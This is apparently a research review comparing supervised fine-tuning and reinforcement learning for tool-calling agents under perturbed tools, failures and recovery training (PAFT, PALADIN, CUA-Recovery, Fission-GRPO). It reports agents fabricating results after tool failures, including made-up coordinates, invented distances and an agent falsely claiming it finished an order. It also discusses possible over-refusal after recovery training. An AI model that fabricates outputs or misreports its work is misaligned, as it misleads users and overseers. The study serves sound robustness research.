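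One agent trained for 800 steps with SFT on worked demonstrations, which updated all of the model's weights. The other trained for 280 steps with GRPO, making eight attempts at each question. A correct answer counted for 0.8 of the reward and the proper format for the other 0.2. When a tool call failed, the environment returned a basic error code without advice. Both methods used a similar amount of computation, and both ran until accuracy on the unchanged tools levelled off.

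The changes affect the user's query, the tools, the replies (observations), or all three at once in a new domain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For most tests of tools and replies, the figure is an average over two or three tools, which the researchers altered one at a time.

| What changed | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
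| **Query:** vaguer or unusual wording | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| **Query:** request buried in small talk | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| **Tools:** new keyword in the call format | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| **Tools:** synonymous name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| **Tools:** extra word in the name | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| **Tools:** random name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| **Tools:** familiar name, forbidding description | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
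| **Tools:** new calculation rule | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| **Tools:** shortcut available | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| **Tools:** reversed order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| **Replies:** new format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| **Replies:** nothing returned | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| **Replies:** error message | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| **Replies:** instruction to change a value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| **Replies:** instruction to use another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
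| **Domain:** medical registration | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The SFT agent handled new formats and most rewording well. It lost less than a point with a new keyword and 17 points with a random tool name, although the total variation distance from training is 1 in both cases. It lost about 25 points or more whenever a reply indicated a problem.

### How the agents failed

Adding one word to a tool's name was sometimes enough to make the SFT agent fail. After `search_map_coordinates` became `search_for_map_coordinates`, the SFT agent in one attempt called the old name, got an error, then made up the place's coordinates and passed them to the distance tool. The agent trained by reinforcement learning used the new name from its first call. Renaming this tool lowered the SFT agent's overall score by less than a point, but changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered it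 by 15 points.

With a random name such as `Tool_r6t7`, only the description shows that the tool looks up ticket prices. The test in which the description forbids normal use is harder, because an agent that relies on the familiar name will pick the wrong tool. In one version, the description of `calculate_distance_by_coords` said that the tool returns a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai and is only for connectivity tests. A different tool did the real calculation. In one failed attempt, the agent entered the coordinates of Beijing and Shanghai into the old tool and reported the output, 300.0, as the distance between two other places.

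The SFT agent did not always apply a new rule it had read. In the calculation test, the factor in the ticket-price tool changed from 0.5 to 0.1. A user asked for the original price of a ticket, and the tool returned 18.8. The agent wrote that the discount was now 0.1, but computed 18.8 / 0.1 as 94.0. The correct result is 188. Dividing by 0.2, the old factor for child tickets, would give 94.

In the tests with empty replies and error messages, the agent had a second tool that did the same thing under another name. When the ticket-price tool returned nothing, the agent had to notice the problem and try the alternative. The SFT agent was 45.8 percent accurate in this test, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning was 50.0 percent accurate. Lv and colleagues also score how quickly an agent stops repeating a failed call, with 1 for immediate adaptation. Both kinds of training made the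 model less likely to look for another way after an explicit error from the ticket-price tool. The untrained model scored 0.58, the SFT agent 0.04 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning 0.15.

Clear instructions helped only the agent trained by reinforcement learning. In one case, the distance tool replied that its `mode` setting had changed and now had to be 3. That agent repeated the call with the new value. The SFT agent invented an explanation of what mode 3 meant and looked up the name for a phone number instead. When a reply recommended a different tool, the adaptation scores for the three tools were between 0.12 and 0.32 for the SFT agent and at least 0.99 for the other. (The paper's printed example of this test shows an SFT agent that does follow the recommendation, so it doesn't illustrate the failure that the scores reveal.)

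In training, the tools looked up coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. The test reversed each lookup, so finding the location of a named place took two calls instead of one. Both agents often acted as if the tools still worked as they had in training.

In the last test, a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed. The SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if it had calculated it. In one attempt, the agent trained by reinforcement learning identified the failure but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. In another, it correctly reported that it could not calculate the distance. The SFT agent also gave an answer when the question itself lacked information. When given the incomplete question "What is the adname for?", where "adname" means a district's name, it answered "adname" without calling any tool.

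### Interpreting the losses

The paper summarises its hardest tests by comparing the SFT agent after 800 steps with the untrained model.

| Test, as the paper labels it | Untrained | SFT, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change: familiar name, forbidding description | −29.8 | −50.4 |
| Accuracy change: instruction to use another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 |
| Accuracy change: reversed tool order | −8.5 | −28.0 |
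| Refusal rate after a fatal error | 12.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's appendix shows that the accuracy changes in at least the first and third rows are percentages of each model's accuracy on the unchanged tools, not percentage points. The first row covers only the ticket-price tool, where the SFT agent fell from 82.3 to 40.8 percent, a loss of 41.5 points. The third row matches the appendix's results for the move to the medical domain. When the tools were reversed, the SFT agent actually lost 51.8 percent of its accuracy and the untrained model lost 31.0 percent. The second row doesn't match the appendix, which gives losses of 40.6 and 20.9 percent for redirection from the ticket-price tool.

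Averaging over all 880 questions also hides how complete some of the failures were. In the tests with error messages and with recommendations of another tool, the SFT agent's adaptation scores for the ticket-price tool are multiples of 1/370, which suggests that 370 of the test questions, or 42 percent, need that tool. If so, the SFT agent's loss of 41.5 points means it lost almost every answer that depended on the tool with the forbidding description. The agent trained by reinforcement learning lost 27 points, or about two thirds of those answers.

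The untrained model's accuracy fell less partly because it started lower. After 800 steps, the SFT agent was still more accurate in every test with solvable questions, so it had kept some, but not all, of the skills it learned from fine-tuning. On refusal, however, it did worse than the untrained model in absolute terms.

Lv and colleagues' numbers support a large change in robustness early in training, but not the steady decline they describe as training continues. The next table gives the SFT agent's accuracy at each checkpoint, with step 0 as the untrained model.

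| Training steps | Unchanged tools | Forbidding description, ticket-price tool | Nothing returned, distance tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 200 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 58.1 |
| 400 | 80.8 | 37.3 | 55.6 |
| 600 | 81.6 | 39.8 | 57.4 |
| 800 | 82.3 | 40.8 | 57.7 |

With the forbidding description, the relative loss rose from 30 to 68 percent in the first 200 steps, then fell to 50 percent. When the distance tool returned nothing, the relative loss rose from 11 to 31 percent between steps 200 and 400, although accuracy in that test barely changed. The loss grew because the agent improved with the unchanged tools but not in that test.

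The checkpoint at 200 steps is also a doubtful baseline. It answered 65.6 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, but 84.7 percent when small talk surrounded them. It made an average of 2.2 calls on the ordinary questions and 3.0 on the longer ones, so it may have stopped too early on the ordinary ones. The results with reversed tools are erratic too. The SFT agent scored between 13 and 17 percent at the first three checkpoints, below the untrained model, and then 39.7 percent at the last. Between the last two checkpoints, its accuracy on the unchanged tools rose by less than a percentage point. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference at a single checkpoint may be partly chance.

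### Where reinforcement learning also fails

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the losses from new names, new calculation rules and recommended replacements, but it did not help when the tool's reply contained no guidance. When the ticket-price tool returned an empty reply, accuracy fell by 41 points, so this agent also lost almost every correct answer that needed the tool. Reversing the tools lowered its accuracy by 48 points, a larger drop than the SFT agent's.

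The agent trained with reinforcement learning was also weaker when the questions changed. Adding small talk around the request reduced its accuracy by 30 points, to 61.0 percent, while the SFT agent still answered 75.2 percent correctly. Even in this one experiment, then, reinforcement learning did not make the agent robust to every kind of change.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the SFT agent learns to ignore replies because every reply in its demonstrations confirms the previous action. The agent trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes mistakes during training, receives error codes and earns less reward if it ignores them. Lv and colleagues also point out that its reward is based on the assumption that every question has an answer, which would explain why it guesses after a fatal error.

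This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The two agents differ in who produced their training attempts, whether failed attempts affected the weights, and how many errors appeared in their histories. Fine-tuning a fresh model on only the successful attempts from reinforcement learning would help separate these factors. If that model also followed redirections, exposure to the agent's own histories would matter more than learning from failures.

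### Clean demonstrations and filtered ones

Lv and colleagues built each of the SFT agent's demonstrations backwards by choosing the starting information and the target answer, then deriving the sequence of calls that connects them. A language model turned the result into a conversation. This process left no failed attempts to filter out, and the study includes no SFT agent trained on unfiltered trajectories for comparison.

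The synthetic demonstrations are cleaner than typical filtered data. They contain no failed calls, while the successful attempts in the five-call task still contained some. They resemble the output of a strict filter that rejects every trajectory with a tool error. The results show what can happen when training data contain no disturbances, but an ordinary filter on the final answer might cause smaller losses. Adding disturbed trajectories to the same demonstrations removes most of the losses, which supports the view that the missing situations matter.

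The link to success filtering is stronger for refusals. If an agent ends an attempt by reporting that the answer is unavailable, the attempt fails a check for the correct answer and the filter discards it. The kept data therefore contain no example of what to do after a history from which no attempt can succeed. A developer can avoid this by including unsolvable tasks and counting a justified refusal as a success.

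The experiment also used only one small model and one simulated service. Lv and colleagues then replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the map provider Amap, collected new traces and retrained both agents. The agent trained with reinforcement learning again retained more accuracy after name changes and redirection, both agents again had trouble with empty replies, and the SFT agent still almost never refused after a fatal error. But they replaced only one of the twelve tools and did not repeat the tests with forbidding descriptions or reversed tools.

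### Other comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning

Part of the OpenAgent losses may come from full fine-tuning, the form of SFT that updates all of a model's weights. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, fine-tuned six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three public collections of tool calls. For SFT they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tried full fine-tuning, as in OpenAgent. LoRA scored 3.5 to 7.6 points higher, depending on the collection. On two of the three, full fine-tuning scored below the model before fine-tuning, although the test questions came from the same collection as the training data.

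Their results show a smaller advantage for reinforcement learning. When models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, GRPO gave the best result in 29 of 54 comparisons, with an average lead over SFT of less than one point. But 18 of the 54 involved models trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so the test data weren't really new to them. In the remaining 36, GRPO was best in 25, and its average lead was 1.4 points. Individual results ranged from a 29-point lead to a 34-point deficit. The choice of training dataset often mattered more than the training method.

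These tests score individual answers and don't require an agent to recover from a changed reply. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the OpenAgent tests of tools by rewriting tool definitions without changing the available actions or possible outcomes. For example, one tool call that changes an order can become a sequence of calls that open a transaction, enter the details and commit the change. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the original tools alone or a mixture of seven versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed, averaged over three training runs for each method.

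| Tool definitions in the test | Untrained | SFT, original tools | RL, original tools | SFT, mixture | RL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 82 | 69 | 81 |
| One tool for each class of functions | 66 | 40 | 71 | 66 | 71 |
| One tool for a whole domain | 36 | 47 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Each action as a transaction | 28 | 18 | 30 | 51 | 62 |
| Tool details available only on request | 7 | 2 | 13 | 74 | 75 |

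SFT on the original tools raised the score slightly in the familiar setting but reduced it by 26 points when each class of functions shared one tool. Reinforcement learning on the original tools caused no such loss but did little for the two hardest versions, so its main advantage was preserving what the model could already do. Large improvements on those two versions required training on them, and the gains extended to new combinations of familiar changes but not to new kinds of change.

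The untrained model's scores already ranged from 7 percent to nearly 80 percent across equivalent definitions, so fine-tuning on clean demonstrations can't be the only cause of such sensitivity. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) renames tools to match the naming patterns a model learned in pretraining. On tasks that need several tools, fine-tuning alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by only one point, to 64.6 percent, while fine-tuning and renaming together raised it to 77.8 percent. But on another set of tasks, the combination scored 2.5 points lower than fine-tuning alone.

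The broader debate began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), a paper by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks. Several replies attribute much of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that models trained with one fixed set of instructions keep following the old instructions when given new ones. Varying the prompts during SFT fixed this without reducing accuracy on the original prompts. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped the models solve harder problems, including larger versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

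*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly argues that generalization on reasoning tasks depends jointly on the data, the optimization and the model's abilities, and isn't a fixed property of the SFT loss.

A theorem in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a level of coverage at which SFT matches reinforcement learning's error guarantee. In its simplified model, a prompt has $K$ possible answers that represent different methods. Reinforcement learning reaches an error of order $K^{-3}$ on any new mixture of these methods. SFT has the same guarantee if every method the test requires has a training probability of at least $1/\log K$. In the paper's experiments on mathematical reasoning, the two approaches also performed similarly when they used the same number of question prompts.

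The theorem doesn't model tools or multi-step attempts, so developers can't use its threshold to decide how many repairs to include. It still helps reconcile the experiments. SFT can generalize when its data cover the behavior the test requires, but the OpenAgent demonstrations contained no redirections, recoveries or refusals.

### Injected faults in other agents

Tool failures remain a problem for existing agents, but what these agents trained on is largely unknown, so their mistakes can't be traced to success-filtered data in particular. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on customer-service and function-calling tasks with and without injected failures. With failures injected, each ordinary tool call had a 60 percent chance of a clean response, and the test capped the number of failures per attempt. Of the 70 combinations of model and task set, 69 scored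 lower with failures, and the largest drop was 46.7 points.

Larger models also did worse when tools failed. GLM-4.7 completed 77.5 percent of the function-calling tasks with reliable tools and 38.5 percent with faults. Some of the smaller drops could be chance, because the smallest task sets have an uncertainty of 5 to 7 points. The tool failure rate is deliberately high, so these scores don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

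Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning in an environment that contained such failures. Its score on 402 new retail tasks with faults rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent, while its score without faults hardly changed. For both figures, the model was tested without the extra recovery notes that it could read during training. So practice with failures helps, but most of the gap to the model's 64.5 percent with reliable tools remained.

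A failed task is less dangerous if the agent admits that it failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) therefore separated honest failures from made-up answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks in a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, then introduced nine types of fault. The results cover 2,100 runs with faults.

| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
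|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Honest failure | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| Fabricated answer | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |

The two Llama models date from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence about newer agents. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still fabricated an answer in 19 percent of runs, over three times as often as DeepSeek-V4. These percentages slightly understate the effect of a fault, because in 118 runs the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. They also count tasks, however, that an agent might have failed even with working tools.

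Agents made up answers most often when a tool returned only part of a result, doing so in 38.3 percent of runs. In one such run, an agent added up half the rows of a file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. When agents were denied access to a file, they made up an answer in only 15.3 percent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 percent. Truncated data look like a normal reply, so agents often accepted them without checking.

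Training on more kinds of error messages would not necessarily fix this, because a truncated result contains no error message. The agent has to check whether the result is complete. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model that monitored the agent, along with code that compared the final answer with the tool outputs. This raised the overall share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent, so the agents could avoid some of these failures without further training.

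Where an error appears in the conversation also affects a model's score. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models. In one comparison, the error was a temporary failure, and the right response was to repeat the call. When the error appeared in the usual tool message, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases.

They then kept the failed call in the history and restated the error in a new user message with a sentence of advice. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. There was no measurable gain on a second benchmark. The ToolMaze result doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its position. However, in separate comparisons with identical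 advice, the position of the message and the history around it changed what the models did next. A low recovery score can therefore mean that a model doesn't recognise the error in that format, even if it is able to recover.

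## Training on disturbed and recovery trajectories

If the success filter leaves too few errors in the training data, a developer can add recovery trajectories. One way to make them is to insert a failure into a successful trajectory and write the actions that repair it. Another is to start from a real failure and continue until the task succeeds.

In the five-call task with $r = 0.1$, the filter keeps 624 attempts with 34 failed calls among 3,120. If a developer inserts one failure and its repair into 30 percent of these attempts, the data contain about 220 failed calls, or 7 percent, which is much closer to the 10 percent that the agent encounters in use. The repairs can also include actions that the behavior policy never took, which success conditioning alone cannot add.

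The mixture also tightens the limit on the loss in use. If a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories is disturbed, the average training loss is

$$L_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{disturbed}}.$$

Losses cannot be negative, so $L_{\text{disturbed}} \le L_{\text{train}}/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the loss on disturbed trajectories is at most about 3.3 times the training loss. The same limit applies in deployment if the trajectories there have the same distribution as the disturbed ones. Without the mixture, this factor was about 62,000 for a model that reacts to the complete history, and error-free demonstrations gave no limit. The total variation distance improves far less, from 0.36 to 0.25.

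That condition is hard to meet, because a developer doesn't know in advance how tools will fail. The mixture gives no limit for kinds of failure that the disturbed trajectories leave out. The results therefore depend on how closely the disturbances in training resemble those in the test.

### Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning

Lv and colleagues applied this idea to the SFT agent from their OpenAgent tests. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), changes only the training data:

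$$D_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{clean}} \cup \alpha \cdot \mathcal{G}(D_{\text{clean}}).$$

The formula describes a dataset in which a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations has passed through a generator $\mathcal{G}$ of disturbances. The default is $\alpha = 0.3$. The generator has three operators:

- **Environmental feedback perturbation** turns a call and its reply, $(a_i, o_i)$, into $(a_i, o_{\text{change}}, a_i', o_i)$. For example, the distance tool might reply that its `mode` setting has changed. The demonstration then repeats the call with the new value and receives the distance.
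- **Solvability boundary perturbation** replaces a reply with a fatal error when no other tool can do the job. If the only distance tool is down, the demonstration ends by stating that the agent cannot calculate the distance.
- **Symbolic representation perturbation** rewrites tool names and documentation. For example, `search_map_coordinates` might become `find_place_position`, with a reworded description of the same function.

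Lv and colleagues tested PAFT on one difficult change from each level of their test suite. Each cell in the table gives the figure for plain SFT, then the figure for PAFT. The accuracy changes are again percentages of accuracy on the unchanged tools, and "new domain" refers to the column that the paper apparently mislabels as reversed tools.

| Training steps | Forbidding description | Instruction to use another tool | New domain | Refusal after a fatal error |
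|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −67.7 / +28.6 | −48.2 / +26.5 | −39.9 / +22.7 | 0.3% / 99.3% |
| 400 | −53.9 / +5.6 | −45.4 / +4.9 | −32.5 / −2.8 | 0.0% / 97.8% |
| 600 | −51.3 / −2.5 | −46.4 / −2.9 | −33.0 / −10.7 | 0.1% / 99.6% |
| 800 | −50.4 / −4.1 | −45.3 / −5.3 | −28.0 / −9.8 | 0.2% / 99.6% |

By the last checkpoint, PAFT had recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to redirection and to tool descriptions that forbade use, and about two thirds of the accuracy lost in the new domain. When the ticket-price tool's description forbade its use, the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost about 30 percent of its accuracy, while PAFT lost 4 percent. Much of the SFT agent's weakness in the earlier tests therefore came from its data, not from SFT itself.

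The positive figures at 200 steps are odd, since a misleading tool description should hardly help an agent. They probably reflect the low baseline of 65.6 percent at that checkpoint. A 28.6 percent improvement on that baseline would be 84.4 percent. The same calculation at 800 steps gives 78.9 percent. Lv and colleagues interpret the early gains as a sign that PAFT prevents overfitting, but the later checkpoints are more reliable. Because the results are relative changes, they also don't show whether training on the disturbed data reduced the agent's accuracy on the unchanged tools.

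An ablation at 800 steps used one operator at a time.

| Operators in training | Forbidding description | Instruction to use another tool | New domain | Refusal after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Names and documentation only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
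| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each operator mainly repairs its own kind of failure. This is clearest for refusal, which only the demonstrations of refusal improved. Learning to follow a correction in a reply does not teach an agent when to give up. The operators overlap more on the forbidding description, where even the fatal errors reduced the loss by 11.5 points. Perhaps any disturbance makes the agent attend somewhat more to its input.

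The exact share of disturbed data matters less. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss in the new domain was 15.8 percent and the refusal rate was 90.4 percent. With $\alpha = 0.4$, they were 11.1 and 96.4 percent. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many disturbances dilute the ordinary demonstrations, but the results for 0.3 and 0.4 differ so little that variation between training runs could explain the difference.

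### How close the training disturbances are to the tests

Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without using the specific variations in the test set, which rules out direct copying. But the kinds of disturbance in training and testing overlap heavily. The paper gives tool redirection as an example of a training disturbance, and it is also the test for that level. The refusal demonstrations and the refusal test both involve a fatal error with no alternative tool. The results on these two tests show that the agent learned the intended response to a familiar kind of problem.

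The other two tests are further from the training data. Training on rewritten names and documentation apparently taught the agent to read descriptions, which helped even when a tool kept its familiar name but its description forbade normal use. The medical domain requires new names, but the tools connect to each other as before. The results are therefore evidence of moderate generalization. They don't cover a new kind of failure, such as a truncated reply, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment with rewritten tool definitions, training on several kinds of change did not help with new kinds.

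Near-perfect refusal may also mean that the agent now refuses too often. In the fatal-error test, a tool replies "The tool is not available," and the agent should stop. In another OpenAgent test, a tool replies "This tool is unavailable now," and the agent should find a second tool that does the same thing. The messages are nearly identical, so the right action depends on whether the list of tools includes a substitute. Among the solvable tests, the PAFT results include redirection, where the reply names the replacement, but not the harder test where the agent has to find the replacement itself. So they don't show whether PAFT made the agent give up on solvable tasks.

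### PALADIN

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of repairs, with more than 50,000 trajectories. They started from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks and demonstrations, and inserted failures from seven classes of error. The pipeline cuts each failed trajectory at its first error and passes the task, the tools, the partial trajectory and the error to GPT-5, which writes a continuation with a repair. If a trajectory contains no error, GPT-5 completes it normally.

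The training loss gives extra weight to the repairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

The second term is the same log-loss, restricted to tokens that follow a "Recovery:" tag. If the first term also includes a repair, each of the repair's tokens counts $1 + \lambda$ times as much as an ordinary token. This weighting has a similar effect to repeating the repairs in the data, so it cannot teach a kind of repair that is missing from the data.

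PALADIN also helps the agent at run time with a dictionary of more than 55 typical failures, each with a recommended action. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar entry and carries out its action. A developer could add such a dictionary without any training, so the gain from retrieval has to be separated from the gain from training on recovery trajectories.

The comparison includes an agent trained only on ToolBench's successful trajectories. On PaladinEval, a test with injected failures, the recovery rate is the share of tool failures an agent recovers from, and task success is the share of tasks it completes.

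| | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-14B | AM-Thinking-V1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovery rate:** untrained | 23.8% | 37.7% | 49.9% | 21.8% |
| Successful trajectories only | 32.8% | 33.5% | 51.4% | 49.2% |
| PALADIN without retrieval | 61.4% | 73.3% | 81.2% | 48.6% |
| PALADIN with retrieval | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 79.8% |
| **Task success:** untrained | 23.6% | 37.5% | 52.9% | 17.5% |
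| Successful trajectories only | 57.4% | 60.4% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| PALADIN without retrieval | 57.3% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 42.7% |
| PALADIN with retrieval | 78.4% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

In Vuddanti and colleagues' tests, training on successes more than doubled Llama's recovery rate, raised Gemma's by 9 points, left AM-Thinking's almost unchanged and lowered Qwen's by 4 points. It also raised task success for all four models. These results contradict the paper's description of the agent trained on successes as unable to recover from failures. Success-only training did not generally reduce recovery in these experiments, although it left much room for improvement. The results don't measure the effect of filtering out failures, which would require an agent trained on ToolBench's failures as well.

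Compared with training on successes, training on repairs raised the recovery rate of three models by 29 to 40 points but did not improve Llama's. Task success improved much less. Without retrieval, it rose by 14 points for AM-Thinking and 6 for Qwen, stayed level for Gemma and fell by nearly 5 for Llama. An agent can respond properly to a failed call and still not finish the task. Some of the gain may also come from imitating GPT-5, which wrote the repairs.

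Retrieval added another 15 to 31 percentage points to the recovery rate. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested a baseline, modelled on a self-correction method called CRITIC, that has access to recovery instructions with probability 0.7. It recovered from 63 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the model, and beat PALADIN without retrieval on all four models. In this test, instructions at the moment of failure helped recovery more than training on 50,000 trajectories did.

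These figures come from a simulation in which GPT-5 imitates the tools, writes the repairs used for training, and grades the results according to guidelines that list the expected recovery strategies. An agent trained on GPT-5's repairs may therefore have an advantage that it would lose with real services. The tasks are also short. PALADIN's efficiency scores imply an average of about three steps per completed task.

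The paper also contains some inconsistencies. It gives Gemma's task success as 78.4 percent in the results table and 87.4 percent in the text, and it describes a rise of 57 percentage points in Gemma's recovery rate as a relative gain of 57 percent. A separate test uses errors missing from the dictionary, but most of the figures the text reports for it are identical to those for PaladinEval, so the claim that recovery extends to unseen errors has little clear support. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026), a follow-up on the same benchmark, redefines the recovery rate as the success of a complete trajectory, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

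### Mistakes that stay hidden

An injected tool error is usually visible at once, but an agent's own mistake may not be. *CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. In one case, a user asks for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, Kimi-K3, fails to open the order history at step 3 but continues. The mistake becomes apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reports that it has completed the task.

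They examined 619 failed attempts by six agents and found a median of 17 steps between the decisive mistake and the first clear sign of it. Training examples that repair each error in the next step would not teach an agent to find mistakes that show up this late.

Hu and colleagues built a training set, CUA-Recovery-Train, from real failures:

1. They combine existing desktop tasks into longer ones and record the correct value at every step.
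2. Agents attempt the tasks, and a comparison with the correct values locates the mistake that caused each failure.
3. The pipeline cuts the attempt at the mistake or up to 25 steps later.
4. The model that will be trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continues from that point with a hint about the mistake. If eight attempts fail, the hint becomes more detailed. After three levels of hints, a stronger model gets one attempt.
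5. The pipeline keeps the first continuation that completes the task and removes the hint from the training input.

This produces 8,577 trajectories that average 60 steps. The model learns only from the continuation, while the mistake stays in its input. This resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the model usually writes its own repair using a hint. The continuations are still filtered for success, as in RFT, but they begin after something has already gone wrong.

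As a control, Hu and colleagues trained the same base model on an equal number of tokens from successful trajectories on the same tasks. They measured both models' error-awareness rate and pass@3. The error-awareness rate is the share of runs in which an agent that takes over a failed attempt explicitly recognises, without being warned, that something went wrong earlier. A language model judges this from the agent's first three passages of reasoning. Pass@3 is the share of cases in which at least one of three runs completes the whole task. In a clean start, the agent begins the task itself, without an inherited mistake.

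| Training data | Error awareness | Partial credit after a mistake | Pass@3 after a mistake | Pass@3 from a clean start (MyPCBench) | Pass@3 from a clean start (Odysseys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful trajectories | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery trajectories | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The recovery data raised error awareness by 15.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the control. This is the cleanest evidence that recovery trajectories add something that additional successful trajectories do not. Training on successes still improved every score a little, and it did not make the ToolBench agents worse either.

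Awareness is much easier to teach than recovery. The trained model completed only 1.9 percent of the tasks it took over. When it took over right at the mistake, Pass@3 rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percent, but it completed no tasks when it took over 20 or more steps later. By then, the screenshot that shows the mistake has reached the edge of the agent's visual memory or dropped out of it. Stronger models also failed most of the time. Across all takeover points, the best Pass@3 was 25.5 percent, by GPT 5.5.

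Every state in the awareness test contains a mistake, so a model that always voiced suspicion would score 100 percent. Training only on histories with mistakes could encourage that habit. The clean-start scores are reassuring, because constant false alarms would probably lower them. On the 184 tasks of MyPCBench, which supplied the original tasks, the model trained on recovery led the control by 10.7 points, a gap that chance would not readily explain. Its 6.5-point lead on the 200 live-web tasks of Odysseys could be chance.

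An improvement from a clean start fits the theory of covariate shift, because the recovery data cover histories that follow a model's own mistakes. But the control does not rule out other explanations. Hu and colleagues don't identify the model that produced the successful trajectories. If it was a stronger agent, the two datasets also differ in how much of their text is on-policy. Hints can also turn failures on hard tasks into usable examples, so the recovery data may contain more hard tasks even though both datasets come from the same pool.

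The trained model also did well on failures by other agents. When it took over Kimi-K3's attempts at the point of the mistake, it reached a Pass@3 of 16.6 percent, while Kimi-K3 reached 11.6 percent. The comparison doesn't include the base model's score on the same attempts, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from training.

### Errors that change during training

A fixed set of mistakes can become outdated because the agent's own errors, such as malformed arguments, change as it improves. Timeouts look the same however good the agent is. To keep its training examples current, *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds them from the errors the model is currently making.

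Their method, Fission-GRPO, extends GRPO. If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ in a group of attempts at the same request, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the attempt's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight attempts fail in the same way and get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from exactly those requests it cannot yet handle.

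Fission-GRPO takes a failed call, appends an error message and samples a new group of attempts from that point. Because the model can see the error message, the group is more likely to contain both successes and failures, which produces nonzero advantages. The method uses the newest failures first, so the training data stay close to the model's current behavior.

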